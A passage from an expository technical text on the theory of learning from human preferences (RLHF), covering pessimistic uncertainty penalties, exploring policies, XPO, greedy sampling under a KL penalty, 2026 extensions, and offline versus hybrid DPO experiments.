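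Only the best policy's coverage appears in this bound. The bound holds even if the dataset is useless for judging thousands of strange answers, because the penalty keeps the learner away from them. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on order C(π\*)·√(d/n) across all problems with this much coverage. The upper bound also holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so if the data don't cover the best policy, the learner can still compete with the best policy they do cover.

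### Pessimism in a language model

This calculation assumes that scores are linear in known features. Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations for neural networks. They regard the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy as one such approximation, because it keeps the policy near responses that resemble the data.

Xiong and colleagues combine an explicit uncertainty penalty with the KL penalty in two ways. The first subtracts the uncertainty of the policy's average features, measured relative to a reference point. If the reference point is π0's average features, π0 has no uncertainty penalty, so with high probability the trained policy is at least as good as π0 under the penalised objective, however poor the data are.

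The second way is easier to use. It subtracts an uncertainty Γ(x,a) from each response's fitted score before training. PPO can maximise this adjusted score directly. In DPO, the adjustment adds Γ(x,w) − Γ(x,l) inside σ, where w is the winner and l the loser. If the winner has the larger uncertainty, this term already accounts for part of its win, so the policy moves towards it less.

There is no simple formula for Γ when the model is a neural network. As a substitute, Xiong and colleagues follow Coste and others in training five reward models separately and subtracting a multiple of the variance of their scores from the reward. This reduced over-optimisation, but it can miss an error that all five models share.

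### A main policy and an exploring policy

Pessimism makes good use of the existing labels but doesn't add new ones. In the table above, suppose the developer can collect 96 more duels. Using them all to compare A with R would reduce A's penalty from 0.42 to 0.30, while using them all to compare B with R would reduce B's penalty from 2.31 to about 0.46. If B kept winning three-quarters of its duels, its worst plausible advantage would rise to 0.64, and the developer would switch to B, which is about half a point better than A.

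For linear scores, Zhu and colleagues mention a simple way to choose labels, which is to compare the two actions whose feature difference the earlier duels cover worst. With language models, this could lead to endless tests of bizarre responses, because almost any strange text differs from the data in some way. Xiong and colleagues therefore restrict the search. Their online method uses two policies in each round:

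1. The main policy maximises the penalised objective with the current fitted scores, without any bonus for exploration.
2. The exploring policy, which they call the enhancer, looks for responses whose advantage or disadvantage relative to the main policy's is most uncertain. Its KL divergence from the main policy, multiplied by β, may not exceed a measure of that uncertainty. It can therefore move far from the main policy only if it would learn a lot by doing so.
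3. Each policy writes one response to every prompt in a batch, and annotators pick the winners.
4. The learner adds the labels to the data and fits the scores again.

Using separate main and exploring policies suits paid annotators better than live users. Only the main policy has to become good, so the learner can choose the exploring policy solely for the information it provides.

The method needs on the order of κ²·d²/ε² labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring a main policy within ε of the optimum. With ten features, scores between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, that is about 260,000 labels, ignoring constants. The bound does not require an initial dataset with good coverage, but if one exists, the exploring policy can be π0. New labels still help in that case because the main policy's responses become more like the best policy's, which the old data may cover only sparsely.

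Developers mostly replace the exploring policy with something simpler. Xiong and colleagues report that Anthropic compared responses from models saved at different stages of training, and that Meta also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are. A third option is to sample several responses from the main policy and keep the one with the highest reward model score. With eight samples, the KL divergence from the main policy is at most log 8 − 7/8 ≈ 1.2. But this selects responses with high fitted scores, which are not necessarily the ones the learner is most uncertain about.

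### When the current policy never tries the best response

Many online methods leave out the exploring policy and sample both responses from the current policy. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration and shows that it can fail even with one context and two actions, when the reference policy almost never takes the better action. The paper proves that, for β below about 0.087, online DPO can remain at least 1/8 short of the optimum in each of the first ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds, with a probability that doesn't depend on β. That is about 260 rounds for β = 0.02, 134,000 for β = 0.01 and 36 billion for β = 0.005.

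A smaller β makes learning harder because it allows the policy to move further from π0, so the optimum can include responses that π0 hardly ever gives. Suppose the better answer has a score of 1 and a probability of one in a million under π0, and the usual answer has a score of 0. With β = 0.01, the optimal policy nearly always gives the better answer, but a learner that samples 2,000 responses from π0 has only a 0.2% chance of seeing it even once.

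Their algorithm, XPO, changes both the sampling and the loss. In each round, the current policy writes one response and π0 writes the other. The algorithm then minimises the DPO loss plus

α·Σ_i log π(ã_i|x_i),

where ã_i is the response that π0 wrote in round i and α sets the strength of exploration. Lowering this term means making π0's typical responses less likely, which moves probability to other responses. The DPO loss keeps the policy consistent with the labels. In the example, early duels pair the usual answer with itself, so every policy fits them equally well and the extra term decides in favour of trying something else. If the new answer loses its duels, the DPO loss pushes its probability down again.

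Xie and colleagues prove that XPO finds a nearly optimal policy without needing good coverage from π0 and without the exponential dependence on 1/β. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a problem that a learner can explore efficiently. It covers multi-step problems in which actions have predictable consequences, such as generating text one token at a time. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched DPO variants that used passive or improvised exploration, with significantly fewer labels. Like any method with a KL penalty, XPO cannot learn to give responses that π0 never gives.

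### Why a KL penalty can make exploration unnecessary

In their paper on greedy sampling, Wu and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. Their algorithm uses no bonus and no pessimism. In each round, it samples one response from the policy that is optimal for the current fitted scores and the other from π0, then refits the scores. Its regret under the penalised objective is only of order log T. Offline, the same approach needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons to come within ε of the optimum, whereas earlier results for general preferences needed 1/ε². Reducing the shortfall by a factor of ten would then take ten times as much data instead of a hundred times.

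The proof relies on two effects of the penalty. First, any response that the optimal policy gives often also has some minimum probability under π0. With scores between 0 and 1, the penalised optimum changes the probability of a response by a factor of at most e^(1/β) in either direction, because exp(r/β) and its average Z both lie between 1 and e^(1/β). A response that the optimal policy gives 10% of the time must therefore have a probability of at least 0.1·e^(−1/β) under π0. Moving from π0 to a candidate policy also increases the average squared error of the scores by a factor of at most e^(1/β), so scores that are accurate on average for π0 can't be badly wrong for the candidate.

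The second effect is that small errors in the scores lower the penalised objective very little. The optimum changes smoothly with the scores, so a small error shifts it only slightly, and the objective is nearly flat around its maximum. The table uses the earlier rose example with β = 1 and shows what happens if the learner underestimates the score of the third answer, the best one.

| Error in the third score | Probability of the third answer | Loss in the penalised objective |
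|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.0012 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.0050 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.020 |

Doubling the error multiplies the loss by about four. Without the penalty, the policy would jump from one action to another, and an error of 0.2 could make it choose an action that is 0.2 worse. The loss would then grow in proportion to the error.

After t rounds, the squared error is of order 1/t. The sum of 1/t over T rounds grows like log T, which gives the log T bound, and over a million rounds it is about 14. If the loss were proportional to the error rather than its square, we would sum 1/√t and get about 2,000.

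This argument does not need a hidden score. Wu and colleagues prove the same rates for general preferences, including cyclic ones. In that setting, the learner fits a preference model and plays the equilibrium of the penalised game. In simulations with six actions and β = 1, greedy sampling had slightly more regret than methods with an exploration bonus, but its regret grew at a similar rate.

### The price of relying on the penalty

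The regret bound contains a factor of e^(1/β), and the offline bound for Bradley–Terry preferences contains e^(2/β). Suppose the compared responses have the same distribution as π0's, the true score function is one of a million candidates, and the learner wants to be within 0.1 of the optimum with 95% confidence. The offline theorem then asks for about 20,000 comparisons if β = 1, but about 13 trillion if β = 0.1. (For general preferences, the factor can be as large as e^(8/β).)

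The results on greedy sampling and passive exploration do not conflict, because both involve an exponential dependence on 1/β. The bound for greedy sampling is logarithmic in T but exponential in 1/β, and online DPO fails over a number of rounds that is also exponential in 1/β. With a strong penalty, the best permitted policy stays close to π0, so ordinary samples are enough to learn it. With a weak penalty, the best policy may depend on responses that ordinary samples almost never contain. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor in their greedy sampling bound is necessary. The result of Xie and colleagues suggests that some exponential dependence is unavoidable without deliberate exploration, though their theorem covers online DPO and not the exact algorithm that Wu and colleagues study.

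Regret in this setting also leaves out the second response, which comes from π0 in every round. If live users see both responses, the regret averaged over the two grows in proportion to T unless π0 is already optimal. The log T bound therefore applies to the policy that a developer would eventually deploy, and isn't directly comparable with the √T bounds for live dueling.

### Extensions from 2026

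The greedy sampling bound also contains the eluder dimension, the measure of complexity mentioned earlier, which can be very large for flexible models. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove it. With direct rewards, their bound for greedy sampling is of order

(1/β)·e^(2/β)·log T·log(N·T/δ),

where N is the number of candidate score functions. They extend the approach to duels, both with Bradley–Terry and with general preferences. Roughly speaking, the new bound has a second factor of e^(1/β) in place of the eluder dimension, which is an improvement for a rich class and a strong penalty. Wang and colleagues also find that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong, while an explicit exploration bonus has the better one when it is weak.

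Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, examine whether these fast rates depend on the KL penalty in particular. They study a family of penalties on the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. One of these adds a chi-squared term to the KL penalty to discourage extreme changes. If a response becomes 100 times more likely, it contributes 100·log 100, or about 460, to the KL penalty, and the chi-squared term adds 99², or 9,801. Both figures are before weighting by the response's old probability.

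For Bradley–Terry preferences, an algorithm with an exploration bonus provably achieves regret of order log T. With the ordinary KL penalty, the bound is of order (1/β)·D·log(N·T/δ), where D is the eluder dimension, so it has no exponential factor. The algorithm also pairs the current policy with the previous round's policy instead of π0. Both responses therefore improve over time, and their combined regret under the penalised objective is also logarithmic. However, computing the bonus requires solving a difficult optimisation problem in every round. A second algorithm avoids this by using the derivative of the penalty as a signal of uncertainty, and its final policy has a shortfall of order 1/T.

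Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, go further and allow any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards at least as sharply as some parabola. Their preference model, which can represent cycles, assigns d features to each response and predicts the outcome of a duel from the products of the two responses' features. They prove that the squared-error effect follows from the curvature of the penalty and the symmetry of the game, so it does not require the KL formula.

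The regret of greedy sampling is then at most the smaller of two quantities, of order (1/β)·(d⁴/c)·(log T)² and d²·√(T/c), where c measures how evenly the available responses cover the features. Neither contains e^(1/β), but the bound requires that the learner can choose responses that vary in every feature. With ten features and β = 1, ignoring constants, the logarithmic quantity becomes the smaller one only after at least two billion rounds. Until then, the guarantee is the usual √T.

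### New labels or new responses?

An early experiment by Xiong and colleagues compared offline and hybrid training with the same number of labels. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model, very small by current standards, and used a larger reward model in place of a human judge. The offline methods used about 77,000 comparisons of responses from the starting model. The hybrid method started with 25,000 of these and collected 52,000 new labels over three rounds of DPO, each time comparing responses from the current policy with responses from π0. The table gives the larger reward model's average score for each trained model.

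| Method | New labels from the judge | Prompts like those in training | Prompts from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the preferred responses | none | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| Offline DPO | none | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| RSO | none | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| Multi-step RSO | none | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Hybrid DPO | 52,000 | 2.67 | 2.46 |

The hybrid method performed best on both sets of prompts. In a separate test on 100 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, it beat offline DPO 42 times, lost 13 times and tied 45 times. Longer responses probably explain little of the gain, since the average length was 263 for the hybrid method and 241 for offline DPO.

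But most of the improvement was possible without collecting new labels. RSO fits a reward model to the old comparisons, generates new responses like those the penalised optimum would produce, labels them with that reward model and then runs DPO. It generates these responses by sampling from π0 and rejecting most of the samples. If a typical response scores 1 point below the best and β = 0.1, it accepts about one sample in 22,000. The multi-step version moves from π0 to the penalised optimum through a series of intermediate policies. With 11 steps, it accepts about 40% of samples at each step.

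On the familiar prompts, multi-step RSO gained 0.44 points over offline DPO and the hybrid method gained 0.52, so training on new responses seems to have mattered more here than having the judge label them. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a reward model generalises better than a policy trained on the same comparisons. They still consider its labels a second choice, because a fitted reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the data. The experiment could not show how serious that problem is in practice, since the judge was itself a reward model and may have been easier to imitate than people are.

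They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model for three rounds, pairing ordinary responses with the best of eight. By the second round, it scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 than a version trained with offline DPO. After the third, it won 30.5% of comparisons with a GPT-4 model, or 24.2% after correction for length, so some of its apparent progress came from longer responses.

Fresh data also gave better results in the more recent experiment by Tsai and colleagues, described earlier. But GPT-4o rated all the new responses and wrote some of them, so we cannot tell how much of the gain a developer could have got by generating new responses and labelling them with a reward model fitted to the old comparisons.
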